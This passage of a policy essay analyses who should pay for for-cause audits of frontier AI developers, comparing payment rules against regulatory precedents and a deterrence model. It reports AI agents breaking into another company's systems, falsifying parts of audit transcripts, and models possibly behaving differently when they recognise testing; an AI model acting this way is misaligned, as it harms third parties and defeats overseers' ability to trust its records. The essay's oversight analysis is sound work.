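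Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the US might need hundreds of public employees for AI auditing. Suppose an agency had 200, each costing $250,000 a year with overheads (an invented figure), for a total of $50 million a year whether or not anything went wrong. With two serious incidents a year and no other work, each investigation would cost $25 million, far more than it would cost to hire outside experts. The agency would be good value only if the same people also tested models routinely, or if serious incidents became common.

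Another question is whether the investigator should be separate from the regulator. The NTSB is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, so it can criticise the regulator when poor oversight contributed to a crash. Under the FRONTIER Act, if an IVO missed a problem, the Under Secretary who licensed it would be in charge of finding out why. Separate public funding for an investigator would avoid this, but Congress would have to create a new body.

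### Arguments over who should pay

A common argument for charging the developer is the one behind "polluter pays" laws. The developer profits from a model while other people bear some of the risk, and the model's price should reflect the cost of keeping them safe. Stein and colleagues make the first half of this argument in saying that advanced AI companies may impose severe costs on people who never agreed to bear them.

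However, the principle does not obviously single out a developer under suspicion. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and an ex-employee makes a false complaint about one of them. Both companies create the same risk, but under a company-pays rule only the accused company pays for an audit. A levy on all developers would follow the principle more closely.

The argument for charging the developer is stronger when an incident triggers the audit. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, so OpenAI had imposed a cost on that company before any audit began, even if it had broken no law. A complaint is much weaker evidence of such a cost. A legislature could make the developer pay after a confirmed incident and the public pay after a complaint or tip. Everyone would know who was paying before the audit started, and the auditors' conclusions could not change that.

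The main objection to the company-pays rule is that a compliant company should not have to pay for being suspected. A UK firm that a skilled person clears gets nothing back, even if the review cost millions. Defenders of the rule can reply that companies pay for routine audits without having done anything wrong, as part of the cost of working in a regulated industry.

I think that reply is only partly convincing, because a routine audit is predictable and every large competitor has one. A for-cause audit comes without warning and falls on one company, which cannot easily raise its prices to cover a cost its rivals do not have. A public-pays rule would spare the company that cost.

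Supporters of the company-pays rule also object to spending taxpayers' money on the oversight of very rich firms. The FRONTIER Act's ad hoc assessments would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, and few voters would want to pay for them. But public funding need not come from general taxation. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, technology companies pay for Ofcom's online safety work through fees based on their worldwide revenue, according to SCL's *Ofcom publishes approach for setting fees and maximum penalties* (2025). Ofcom published its first list of invoiced companies in October 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*. Individual providers also pay for their own skilled persons.

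Taxpayers also benefit from the investigations they fund. When the NTSB explains a crash, every airline can learn from it. The report on OpenAI's agents was similarly useful to other developers. If the company under investigation pays, its rivals get the lessons free, which is a reason for the public or the industry to contribute when the main aim is to learn what went wrong. That reason is weaker when the aim is to establish whether one company broke a rule.

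### Developers that cannot afford an audit

A small company may be unable to pay for an audit. This is a concern in UK finance, where the FCA can order a review of a firm of any size. Of the 31 reviews it ordered in the year to March 2026, only three concerned firms with a dedicated supervision team, which the FCA assigns to the firms that could affect consumers and markets most. Another 27 concerned firms that it supervises in groups. Some of those are large businesses, but £2.5 million could ruin a small one.

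Current AI laws and bills mostly avoid the problem because they require outside audits only of companies above a revenue threshold. The table shows what an audit would cost a company that had just reached each threshold. One column uses the $640,000 estimate for the OpenAI inquiry, and the other uses a hypothetical $5 million audit.

| Threshold | $640,000 audit, share of revenue | $5 million audit, share of revenue |
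|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, large: $50 million over three years | 1.3% | 10% |
| FRONTIER Act, very large: $5 billion over three years | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Illinois: $500 million in one year | 0.13% | 1% |

The very large companies could easily afford an ad hoc assessment. The 10% figure is less alarming than it looks because a company in that tier must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI. A $5 million audit would add at most 0.5% to its spending. If Illinois added for-cause audits at its present threshold, the cost would be noticeable but manageable for most companies.

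However, revenue is an imperfect measure of whether a company has cash. A developer with $500 million in revenue may be spending several times that and relying on investors, who could withdraw after a serious incident. The thresholds are also based only on past revenue. If officials suspended the developer's main model, its income could collapse just as the auditors' invoices arrived.

The thresholds also prevent the Under Secretary from ordering an ad hoc assessment if a start-up with little revenue trains a dangerous model and loses control of it. The start-up would avoid an unaffordable bill only because nobody could audit it. Legislators could close this gap by basing the developer's share on its revenue, as Ofcom does with its fees, and having the public pay the rest. If the share were limited to 1% of annual revenue, a start-up earning $20 million would pay $200,000 towards a $640,000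 audit and the public would pay $440,000.

Someone also has to bear the risk that the developer never pays. Under Ofcom's rule, the skilled person bears it, because they can get a court order but cannot collect from a company with no money. An auditor who expected this would ask for payment in advance or turn the job down, so the developers closest to bankruptcy would be the hardest to audit. A public guarantee of the auditor's fee would solve that, and it would cost the government nothing unless a developer failed to pay.

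## Rules under which the bill follows the result

A British firm pays for a skilled person's review even if the reviewer finds nothing wrong. American taxpayers fund the NTSB's investigation of a crash even if a manufacturer's faulty part caused it. A legislature that finds both outcomes unfair can make who pays depend on the auditors' findings.

Under the finding-based and pay-unless-cleared rules, who pays depends on the audit's result. The table shows who would ultimately pay under each of the four rules, where "public" means the government or another outside funder.

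| Rule | Cleared | Inconclusive | Breach found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-pays | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Public-pays | Public | Public | Public |
| Finding-based | Public | Public | Developer |
| Pay-unless-cleared | Public | Developer | Developer |

The last two rows differ only in the middle column, so choosing between those rules means choosing who has the burden of proof, that is, who pays if the audit is inconclusive. This burden applies only to the bill, so a government would still have to prove a violation to fine a developer after an inconclusive audit.

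The main reason to put the burden on the developer is that the developer controls the evidence. It decides what its systems log, how long to keep the logs and who writes down the reasons for a decision. If the public pays whenever the evidence is thin, a developer saves money by keeping thin records.

The main objection to a pay-unless-cleared rule is that developers would have to pay whenever auditors' methods were too weak to clear them. Until auditors can rule out deception, the rule might work much like a company-pays rule. Under a finding-based rule, by contrast, the public will nearly always pay if auditors can rarely prove a breach.

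The number of inconclusive audits also depends on how sure the auditors have to be. If they only had to say whether compliance or a breach was more likely, almost every audit would have a clear result, and the two rules would nearly always make the same party pay. If they had to be 95% sure either way, a developer they thought 80% likely to have complied would get an inconclusive result, and would pay under one rule but not the other. A statute that makes payment depend on the result needs to set this standard of proof.

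### Fees after a failed inspection

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law, charges a business for inspectors' time only if they find a "material breach", according to HSE's *What is fee for intervention?* A breach is material if the inspector considers it serious enough to write formally to the business and require action. The letter must identify the relevant law and give reasons. HSE does not charge for advice, even in writing.

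The rate is £188 an hour (HSE, 2026). The fee covers the entire original visit, as well as time spent on reports, specialist advice and helping the business put things right. If a visit took 30 hours and only two concerned the breach, the business would owe £5,640 for the visit, rather than £376 for those two hours.

If an inspector from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) suspects a breach but cannot establish one, HSE sends no bill and bears the cost of the visit. Similarly, under Article 15 of the EU's Regulation 2019/1020, member states can let authorities recover product-testing costs from a company when its product does not comply.

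The FDA charges food factories nothing for an inspection that finds a problem, but Congress told it to charge for going back to check that the factory has fixed it. FDA's *Food Safety Modernization Act Domestic and Foreign Facility Reinspection* (2025) set the rate for the year to September 2026 at $339 an hour, or $376 if inspectors travel abroad. The agency calculated these rates by dividing an employee's full yearly cost, $367,125, by the 1,160 hours a year the employee is available for such work, then adding travel. An average domestic inspection takes about 45 hours, so a reinspection of that length would cost about $15,300.

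The factory owes this fee only if the earlier inspection found a violation "materially related" to food safety. Using the wrong font size on a label would not count. If the inspection did find such a violation, the factory pays even if the reinspection shows that it has corrected everything. Both sides therefore know who will pay before the reinspection begins, and its findings cannot change that.

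In 2011 the FDA decided not to send invoices for food reinspections until it had published a way for small firms to request a reduction, and in July 2025 it was still waiting. Any relief for small AI developers should therefore be written into the statute. The FDA has a separate reinspection fee for facilities that compound (mix) medicines, and it expects 87 of them to be registered in fiscal year 2027, according to Lachman Consultants' *Outsourcing Facility Fee Rates for FY 2027* (2026).

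A reinspection fee would suit ad hoc assessments under the FRONTIER Act that check whether a developer has made the corrections an earlier assessor recommended. If the earlier assessor had found a breach, the developer would have caused the need for the second assessment, and nobody would have to argue about an inconclusive result.

### Royalty audits

Musicians, broadcasters and inventors often license their work for a royalty that the licensee calculates, so they need a way to check the amount. The owner usually pays for an audit, but some contracts make the licensee pay if the auditor finds a significant underpayment, according to the accounting firm Weaver's *Are Your Licensees Paying the Right Royalties?* (2018).

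For webcasting royalties, the rule in the eCFR's *Auditing payments and distributions* (the eCFR is the online edition of US federal regulations) requires whoever asked for the audit to pay for it, unless the auditor determines that the net underpayment was 10% or more. In that case, the party that underpaid owes the reasonable costs of the audit as well as the missing royalties.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Verification of a Statement of Account for secondary transmissions* sets a more gradual scale for cable and satellite companies, which pay royalties for retransmitting broadcast programmes.

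| Net underpayment | Who pays the auditor |
|---|---|
| None, or up to 5% | Copyright owners |
| More than 5% but less than 10% | Half each |
| 10% or more | Cable or satellite company |

The company's share of the auditor's costs cannot exceed the underpayment. Suppose a $60,000 audit shows that a company underpaid by 12% on reported royalties of $400,000, or $48,000. The company owes $48,000 in royalties and another $48,000 towards the audit, and the owners pay the remaining $12,000.

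The scale still has sharp steps. The company pays half of the auditor's costs at 9.9% and all of them, subject to the cap, at 10%, so a small difference in the auditor's calculation can double the company's bill.

The same regulation allows something close to a for-cause audit. An initial audit of a cable system or satellite carrier can cover only two of its half-yearly statements. If the auditor finds an underpayment of 5% or more, the owners can extend the audit to all earlier statements still within the time limit. The same scale determines who pays for the extended audit.

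Royalty audits are easier than AI audits because the auditor can usually express the result as a percentage, and because an owner who proves an underpayment gets money back, which may cover the cost of the audit. An AI safety regulator would have neither advantage.

Companies that extract oil on federal land owe royalties on its value. Under another rule in the eCFR, the agency that collects the royalties can act if it "cannot determine" whether a company valued its oil properly, for any reason, including the company's failure to hand over documents. The rule does not concern audit fees, but it is a precedent for holding uncertainty against the company, as a pay-unless-cleared rule would.

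### Refunds for people the government wrongly pursued

US law sometimes makes the government reimburse a party that has beaten it. The Equal Access to Justice Act covers formal agency hearings and most civil court cases, while section 7430 of the Internal Revenue Code covers tax disputes. Under both, the government can avoid paying by showing that its position was "substantially justified".

An agency can lose a case and still owe nothing, because this test is fairly easy to meet. The government needs a reasonable basis in law and fact, according to *Equal Access to Justice Act*, a guide by ACUS, the federal body that studies how agencies work. One federal appeals court asks whether there was a reasonable basis for the facts alleged and for the legal theory, and a reasonable connection between the two. Another, the Fifth Circuit (1992), applied the same standard to section 7430 and described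 it as "justified in substance or in the main".

| | Equal Access to Justice Act | Section 7430 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest business covered | Net worth of $7 million and 500 employees | The same |
| Usual cap on lawyers' fees | $125 an hour, which can rise for inflation or special factors | $125 an hour, adjusted each year for inflation |
| Who has to prove that the government's position was justified | The government | The government |
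| Refund even if the government's position was justified | Possible if its demand was excessive | Possible if the taxpayer had offered at least as much as it turned out to owe |

The last row matters for partial findings. In a 2004 case that ACUS describes, an agency had sought $126,000 in penalties but could impose only $7,000, and the court awarded the company part of its fees. In a tax case, if the taxpayer makes a formal "qualified offer" of $300,000, the government refuses it and a court then sets the tax at $280,000, the taxpayer can recover reasonable costs from the date of the offer. The IRS, the US tax agency, confirms in its staff manual that this applies even when its position was substantially justified.

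Section 7430 adds a presumption against the IRS if it did not follow its own published guidance. A similar presumption would suit AI audits. If a regulator had published the triggers for a for-cause audit and then ordered one when none of them had been met, it would have to explain why the developer should not get a refund.

Neither section 7430 nor the Equal Access to Justice Act, as written, would do much for an audited AI developer. Frontier developers are far too large to qualify for either. Section 7430 also covers only the costs a taxpayer incurs from about the time the IRS formally proposes more tax, which leaves out the audit itself. The Equal Access to Justice Act applies to hearings and lawsuits, so a company that an agency investigates without taking further action has no judgment in its favor to rely on.

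The hourly cap would also leave most of the labour cost unrefunded. The $240,000 of labour estimated for the OpenAI inquiry represents 480 hours, if each investigator worked 40 hours a week. A refund at $125 an hour would come to $60,000.

AI law could borrow the test in these statutes, which depends on whether the government had a good reason to proceed, regardless of whether the other side was innocent. A legislature could add it to a company-pays rule, so that a cleared developer would get its money back only if the regulator had no reasonable basis for ordering the audit. After the break-in at Hugging Face, an order to audit OpenAI would easily have met this test, and OpenAI would have paid even if the auditors had cleared it. A developer audited over an allegation it could have disproved with one phone call would get a refund.

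US federal construction contracts are more generous to the party under suspicion. *Inspection of Construction* (1996), a standard clause in the federal purchasing rulebook (the FAR), lets the government tear out finished work to examine it. If the work is defective in any material respect and the contractor or its subcontractors are at fault, the contractor pays for the examination and the rebuilding. If the work meets the contract's requirements, the government compensates the contractor and allows extra time for any delay. Neither the contractor's size nor the strength of the government's suspicion affects who pays.

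The clause does not cover an examination that settles nothing, for example because the demolition destroyed the evidence. The contractor has to supply the labour and materials up front and is entitled to compensation only if the work turns out to meet the requirements, so it would probably bear the cost of an inconclusive examination. When a rule does not address inconclusive results, the loss tends to stay with whoever paid first. A statute that made a developer pay in advance and refunded it "if cleared" would therefore create a pay-unless-cleared rule, perhaps unintentionally.

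### What an AI developer could be cleared of

Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both require auditors to check whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. Whether auditors can tell depends on how specific the framework's commitments are. For example, if a developer promised to test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to have a named executive sign off the results before release, auditors could look for the test records and the signature. If it promised only to "maintain safeguards appropriate to the level of risk", they would struggle to prove either a breach or compliance.

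A vague promise saves the developer money under a finding-based rule and costs it money under a pay-unless-cleared rule. The pay-unless-cleared rule therefore has the advantage of giving developers a reason to make commitments that outsiders can check. But both rules also reward a developer for promising very little, because such a framework is easy to satisfy, so legislators would need to set minimum commitments. Auditors would also need to use the version of the framework in force at the time of the incident, or a developer could rewrite it afterwards.

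Brundage and colleagues would have auditors check regulations and industry best practice too. That would catch a developer with an empty framework, but best practice in AI changes quickly and experts disagree about it, so it seems a poor basis for deciding who pays a bill that could run to millions of dollars.

A harder problem is that no evaluation can prove that a dangerous property is absent. If 300 independent runs of a test produce no failures, auditors can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and a 1% failure rate among 20,000 agents would mean 200 failures. The model might also behave differently outside the test, or if it recognised that it was being tested.

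Who pays for the audit should depend on the developer's conduct, because a developer that had to prove its model was safe would never be cleared. Auditors can establish whether the developer ran the tests it had promised, acted on the results, restricted its agents' access as described and reported the incident on time. A developer that did all of this would be cleared for billing purposes, even if the auditors also concluded that the model was too risky to release. The regulator could still restrict the model.

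A clearance also needs a date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the models and the software around them. If something goes wrong after the developer changes an audited system, that should lead to a new audit, not reopen the old bill. But a cleared developer could lose its refund if it emerged that it had concealed evidence. The construction clause similarly makes the government's acceptance of work final except for latent defects, fraud and gross mistakes amounting to fraud.

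### When the evidence is incomplete

The OpenAI inquiry shows that an audit can reach firm conclusions and still leave gaps. Wijk and colleagues established that about 700 agents took part in the attack, but their final dataset still lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. They also found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale.

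Gaps like these matter much more when auditors are trying to clear a developer than when they are trying to prove a breach. One reliable transcript can prove that an agent attacked another company, but the auditors would need nearly all the transcripts to show that no agent attacked anyone else. In a very large incident, a developer is therefore likely to have trouble proving that it complied, even if it hands over everything it has.

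A fairer rule would let the reason for the gap determine who pays. If the developer had a duty to keep the missing records, or had them and did not produce them, it should pay. If the auditors' own tools were inadequate, or if no reasonable logging system would have captured the activity, the public should pay. The oil royalty rule makes no such distinction, but it concerns sales records, which an oil company can reasonably be expected to have.

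Records falsified by the developer's own AI agents are a difficult case. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, so a rule based only on human fault would leave the public paying for the audit. Charging the developer seems better, because it chose to run the agents and only it could have kept the logs out of their reach.

Sorting gaps in the evidence by their cause adds work, because the auditors would have to investigate why evidence was missing as well as what happened. They could limit this work by agreeing on a list of necessary records at the start of the audit and noting which ones the developer failed to supply.

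### Partial findings

A large audit will rarely end with one result. Suppose a regulator orders a $1 million audit that covers four questions (the figures are invented).

| Question | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer run the tests it had promised? | $100,000 | Cleared |
| Did it limit its agents' internet access as described? | $500,000 | Breach found |
| Did it report the incident on time? | $50,000 | Cleared |
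| Did its monitoring work as described? | $350,000 | Inconclusive |

Under a materiality threshold, the developer pays for the whole audit if any breach is serious enough. Under a proportionate split, it pays in proportion to the share of questions decided against it. The regulator could also charge only for the parts of the audit that found a breach. Under a pay-unless-cleared rule, it would charge for every part that did not clear the developer.

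| Design | Developer pays, finding-based | Developer pays, pay-unless-cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Materiality threshold, serious breach | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Materiality threshold, minor breach | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Proportionate split | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Charge by part | $500,000 | $850,000 |

HSE uses a materiality threshold, which is the cheapest design to run because nobody has to divide up the auditors' hours. It also stops a trivial lapse from producing a huge bill. But it makes a large sum depend on one judgment, whether a breach was serious, and the developer would have a strong reason to contest it. In the pay-unless-cleared column, the threshold does not help the developer with the minor breach, because the question about monitoring is still open.

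A proportionate split avoids a sudden jump in the developer's share of the bill. It works for royalties because a 7% underpayment means the same thing at every company. Counting the audit questions decided against an AI developer is much cruder, since a late report would carry as much weight as an AI agent breaking into another company. The regulator could also change the developer's share by splitting one question into three. Weighting the questions in advance would help, but few regulators will know which one matters most before the audit starts.

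Charging by part ties the bill to the work that the breach made necessary. It requires auditors to record their time by question, which should not be difficult. Under the cable and satellite regulation, auditors already send both sides an itemised statement of their costs every month. US courts divide up costs in a similar way when they award legal fees. ACUS describes a case in which a court reduced an award because the winning side's lawyers had spent considerable time on a related claim that failed.

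These rules are hard to apply to work that serves more than one question. At OpenAI, investigators used the same set of about 1,300 transcripts to help answer several questions. The simplest solution is to divide shared costs in proportion to the hours that auditors spend directly on each question. Someone will still have to decide who pays for a week that auditors spent on a lead that went nowhere.

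For an audit costing millions, charging by part, with a threshold that excuses minor breaches, seems worth the extra accounting. For a small audit, the accounting and disputes could cost more than charging by part would save, and HSE's approach would be better.

The cap in the cable and satellite regulation would be harder to copy because a safety breach has no underpayment to set the limit. Legislators could cap the developer's share at the maximum fine for the breach, but fines in current AI laws and bills can be lower than the cost of an audit, so the public would often pay the rest.

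### Who decides, and who hears the appeal

In webcasting, the auditor's determination is enough to shift the cost of the audit to the licensee. Another federal royalty rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020) shifts it only once an underpayment of 10% or more has been "finally determined", which presumably lets the licensee contest the auditor's figure before paying.

For AI, the auditors should report a result and reasons for each question, since they have seen the evidence. The regulator could then apply the cost rule and issue the bill. Letting the regulator decide the results would be riskier, because if its budget covers the audits of developers that complied, it saves money whenever it finds a breach.

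The cable and satellite regulation deals with a similar conflict by limiting contact. After an initial meeting about the scope and methods, the auditor may not discuss the audit privately with the copyright owners until the final report, unless the auditor suspects fraud or the licensee has declined to join the conversation. The licensee sees the draft first and has up to 30 days to discuss errors with the auditor. It then has 14 days to write a rebuttal to the final version, and the auditor must attach the rebuttal to the report. A similar procedure would let an AI developer correct mistakes without controlling the conclusion, and would keep the regulator from pressing the auditor to find a breach.

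A developer also needs somewhere to appeal. HSE's inspectors decide whether a business owes HSE money, which is a conflict of interest. In 2017 HSE moved disputes to an independent panel after a business applied for judicial review, according to Designing Buildings Wiki's *Fee for intervention FFI*. According to HSE's *What if I don't agree with my invoice?*, the panel has a lawyer as chair and two members with practical experience of health and safety management. A business has 21 days to start a dispute after HSE answers its initial query, and it can dispute part of an invoice while paying the rest. It gets its money back if it wins, but also pays for the panel's time if it loses.

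A panel for AI audits could have the same structure, with machine-learning and security experts in place of the safety managers. Its members would have to see trade secrets, so they would need confidentiality duties and no ties to rival developers. Making the loser pay for the panel would discourage weak appeals by a company with billions in revenue, but a small developer might need an exemption.

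The panel should be able to review the auditors' result and the bill without waiting for a court to decide whether the developer broke the law, which could take years. The developer could pay after the panel's decision and get a refund with interest if a court later found that it had not broken the law.

Appealing could also put the developer at risk in other proceedings. The law firm Weightmans warns that HSE can use a company's response to a breach notice as evidence in a later prosecution. An AI developer facing lawsuits over an incident might pay a bill it thought was wrong rather than explain itself in writing. Legislators could prevent this by barring courts from using a developer's payment, or anything it says in a cost appeal, as evidence that it broke the law.

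## How the rule affects the reward for breaking the rules

Breaking a safety commitment can save a developer money. If it skips a test it promised to run, it avoids the cost of the test and may release its model sooner. It has to weigh that gain against the chance that a regulator will order a for-cause audit, and what the audit and any fine would cost. The payment rule affects how much the developer would pay for the audit, so it could affect how often developers break the rules.

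### A simple model

A risk-neutral developer cares only about how much money it gains or loses on average. It will break a rule if the gain exceeds the extra amount it expects to pay by violating the rule instead of complying. That extra amount is the deterrent, so a cost the developer would bear either way gives it no reason to comply.

The deterrent has two parts:

- the fine, multiplied by how much a violation raises the chance of a fine
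- the cost of the audit, multiplied by how much a violation raises the chance of having to pay for it

In this hypothetical example, the regulator audits 40% of violators. It also audits 10% of compliant developers, because careful companies have accidents and receive complaints too. An audit costs $2 million, the fine for a breach is $1 million, and the auditors sometimes make mistakes.

| Audited developer | Breach found | Inconclusive | Cleared |
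|---|---|---|---|
| Violator | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Compliant | 5% | 25% | 70% |

The fine is the same under every payment rule. A violator has a 28% chance of being fined (40% × 70%), so its expected fine is $280,000. A compliant developer has a 0.5% chance of being fined by mistake, so its expected fine is $5,000. The fine therefore adds $275,000 to the deterrent, and under a public-pays rule this is the entire deterrent.

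Under a finding-based rule, the violator also has a 28% chance of paying for the $2 million audit, an expected cost of $560,000. The compliant developer expects to pay $10,000, so the rule adds $550,000 to the deterrent, bringing it to $825,000.

Under a company-pays rule, the violator pays for every audit, so it expects to pay $800,000, while the compliant developer expects to pay $200,000. The $600,000 difference raises the deterrent to $875,000.

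Under a pay-unless-cleared rule, the violator pays for 95% of its audits, at an expected cost of $760,000, while the compliant developer pays for 30% of its audits, at an expected cost of $60,000. The $700,000 difference brings the deterrent to $975,000.

| Rule | Deterrent | Audit bill a compliant developer expects |
|---|---|---|
| Public-pays | $275,000 | $0 |
| Finding-based | $825,000 | $10,000 |
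| Company-pays | $875,000 | $200,000 |
| Pay-unless-cleared | $975,000 | $60,000 |

Making violators pay for their audits at least triples the deterrent, mostly because the audit costs twice as much as the fine. The three rules that do this differ much less from one another in how strongly they deter. The pay-unless-cleared rule deters the most and costs a compliant developer less than a third as much as the company-pays rule. The finding-based rule costs a compliant developer far less still.

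### When a refund adds deterrence

Refunding some developers strengthens the deterrent if compliant developers collect the refund more often than violators do. In the example, 7% of compliant developers are audited and cleared (10% × 70%), compared with 2% of violators (40% × 5%). Complying therefore raises the chance of saving the $2 million audit bill by 5 percentage points, which is worth $100,000. The reward for breaking the rules is lower by that amount under the pay-unless-cleared rule than under the company-pays rule.

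If the regulator rarely audits compliant developers, few of them collect the refund. Suppose it audits only 2% of them and still audits 40% of violators. Then 1.4% of compliant developers and 2% of violators collect the refund. Because violators are more likely to collect it, the company-pays rule deters slightly more than the pay-unless-cleared rule. The two rules deter equally when the regulator audits about 2.9% of compliant developers.

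| Rule | Regulator audits 2% of compliant developers | 10% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-pays | $279,000 | $275,000 | $260,000 |
| Finding-based | $837,000 | $825,000 | $780,000 |
| Company-pays | $1,039,000 | $875,000 | $260,000 |
| Pay-unless-cleared | $1,027,000 | $975,000 | $780,000 |

In the last column, the regulator audits compliant and violating developers at the same rate, as it might if it chose companies at random. A company-pays rule then adds no deterrence beyond the fine, because a developer expects the same audit bill whether or not it complies. Charging the company regardless of the result deters violations only if violators are more likely to be audited.

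So the case for a refund depends on how strong the evidence must be to trigger an audit. If regulators audit on anonymous tips, many of the audited developers will be innocent and a refund will add a lot of deterrence. If they audit only on strong evidence of a breach, it may add none. Even then, the loss is small. With a 2% audit rate, the refund reduces deterrence by $12,000 and cuts the compliant developer's expected audit bill from $40,000 to $12,000.

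Similarly, charging for inconclusive audits adds deterrence only if violators have them more often than compliant developers do. In the original example, 10% of violators and 2.5% of compliant developers have them, so charging for them adds $150,000 to the deterrent.

That may not hold for AI, where clearing a developer takes much fuller records than proving a breach. Suppose auditors find a breach at 80% of the violators they audit, clear 5% and cannot decide on 15%. Among the compliant developers they audit, they wrongly find a breach at 5%, clear 30% and cannot decide on 65%. With the original audit rates, 6% of all violators and 6.5% of all compliant developers would have inconclusive audits. The pay-unless-cleared rule would then deter slightly less than the finding-based rule ($935,000 versus $945,000). It would also raise a compliant developer's expected audit bill from $10,000 to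 $140,000.

This is a serious objection to a pay-unless-cleared rule for AI developers, since the rule needs auditors who can usually clear the innocent.

### Fines and the cost of enforcement

The economist Gary Becker started much of the modern work on this subject with *Crime and punishment* (1968), which treated government spending on catching offenders and the size and form of the punishment as policy choices. Because enforcement is costly, there is a level of crime that minimises society's total losses, as Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, and that level is normally above zero. For example, a regulator should not spend $2 million to find out whether a developer filed a form a day late.

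Large fines can replace frequent audits. Under a public-pays rule, a regulator that audited everyone a tenth as often and fined violators ten times as much would deter a risk-neutral developer just as strongly, at a tenth of the cost. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) simulates three types of people who report their own type, and finds that the best policy audits fewer reports as the penalty for lying rises.

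Using larger penalties in place of frequent audits works less well when the deterrent is the audit bill, because a developer that is rarely audited rarely pays that bill. It also stops working once the fine equals everything the offender owns.

In *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* (working paper 1990, published 1992), Polinsky and Shavell asked whether a fine should include the cost of enforcement. They distinguished fixed costs, which do not depend on how many people break the law, from variable costs, which rise with the number of offenders. Testing a lake for pollution is a fixed cost, because the agency pays for the test even if nobody has polluted the lake. Prosecuting polluters is a variable cost. Only the variable costs belong in the fine, because one more violation does not add to the fixed costs.

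Their basic formula is:

Fine = harm ÷ chance of detection + cost of imposing the fine

Suppose a polluter causes $10,000 of harm, the agency catches half of all polluters, and imposing a fine costs $3,000. The right fine is $23,000. A polluter then expects to pay $11,500, which is the $10,000 of harm plus the $1,500 in enforcement costs it can expect to cause.

Another version of the formula covers an investigation that may fail:

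Fine = harm ÷ (chance of detection × chance that the investigation leads to a fine) + cost of investigation ÷ chance that it leads to a fine + cost of imposing the fine

The agency has to add more than the cost of one investigation to each fine, because the offenders who pay must also cover the investigations of guilty people that ended without a fine. If an investigation costs $1,000 and one in three investigations of guilty people ends in a fine, the agency should add $3,000 to each fine, plus the cost of collecting it.

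In the audit example, auditors find a breach at 70% of the violators they audit, so the charge for a $2 million audit should be about $2.86 million. A finding-based rule that billed only the actual cost would collect an average of $560,000 per violator, audited or not, while the audits would cost an average of $800,000 per violator.

Polinsky and Shavell assumed that enforcement reaches only people who have done something harmful. A for-cause audit can also reach a compliant developer, so the cost of a violation is only the cost of the extra auditing it causes. In the example, the extra auditing costs $600,000, because the regulator would have spent an average of $200,000 auditing the developer even if it had complied. The company-pays rule charges the developer exactly $600,000 for a violation. The finding-based rule charges $50,000 too little, and the pay-unless-cleared rule charges $100,000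 too much.

The strongest deterrent is not always the best. If the fine already reflected the harm, the company-pays rule would give developers the right incentive, and the pay-unless-cleared rule would deter some violations worth tolerating. But a $1 million fine is unlikely to reflect the harm. If a violation caused $10 million of expected harm (another hypothetical figure), the formula would give a fine of about $38.6 million, including only $2.9 million for the audit. Charging developers slightly too much for the audit would close little of the gap between $1 million and $38.6 million.

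By Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, an agency could bill little for its own salaried investigators, but it could bill nearly all of the cost of hiring an IVO for each case, because that cost is variable.

A legislature could instead match the $975,000 deterrent of the pay-unless-cleared rule by having the public pay for audits and raising the fine to about $3.55 million. A compliant developer would then expect to pay about $18,000 in mistaken fines, compared with $65,000 in mistaken fines and audit bills under the pay-unless-cleared rule.

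*Shifting Plaintiffs Fees Versus Increasing Damage Awards* (Kaplow 1993) concludes that courts in private lawsuits could keep the same deterrent by awarding higher damages instead of making losing defendants pay plaintiffs' legal fees. This would avoid the most expensive lawsuits, because having their fees paid is worth most to the plaintiffs with the highest fees.

Higher fines have problems too. Polinsky and Shavell note that people resist larger fines harder, for example by hiding assets, which makes enforcement more expensive. Mistaken findings also do more damage when the fine is large. Kaplow's *Optimal Design of Private Litigation* (2017) extended Becker's approach to cases in which the law can discourage harmless acts as well as harmful ones. A developer worried about a mistaken finding might drop a useful, legal experiment. A legislature that has capped fines at $1 million may also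 find it easier to charge for audits than to raise the cap.

### Rewarding companies that told the truth

Economists who study tax audits have gone further than refunding the cost of the audit. *Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) considers an authority that wants to collect money from people whose wealth it does not know. Each person reports their wealth and pays a tax, and the authority audits some of the reports. The most efficient schemes charge more up front and give a rebate to anyone whose audit shows they told the truth. Honest people therefore prefer to be audited, or at least do not mind.

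A hypothetical example shows why this works. Some people have $100 and others have $200. The authority wants an average of $50 from each poorer person and $120 from each richer person. It takes everything from any richer person it catches lying.

If the authority charges $50 to everyone who reports $100, whether or not it audits them, a richer person who lies and avoids an audit keeps $150. The authority then has to audit about 47% of these low reports to make lying unprofitable. If it instead charges $77 and refunds all of it to people it audits and finds honest, it needs to audit only 35% of them, about a quarter fewer. Honest poorer people still pay $50 on average, but a liar pays $77 if not audited and loses everything if audited.

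Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, similarly found that when people dislike risk, the authority should audit some reports at random and reward people whose reports prove truthful. The same reasoning applies to insurance claims.

For AI, this would mean that when auditors clear a developer, it receives more than the cost of the audit, perhaps to cover its staff time or a delayed release. A developer might then welcome an audit. In the main example, a $1 million payment to cleared developers would add $50,000 of deterrence, because 7% of compliant developers would receive it, compared with 2% of violators.

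Two of Border and Sobel's assumptions make the refund work better in their model than it would for a frontier developer. Their auditors never make mistakes, so a liar never collects the refund. Their authority also audits honest low reports as often as dishonest ones, because it cannot tell them apart beforehand. A for-cause audit usually starts with evidence that points towards violators, so fewer compliant developers would be audited and collect a refund.

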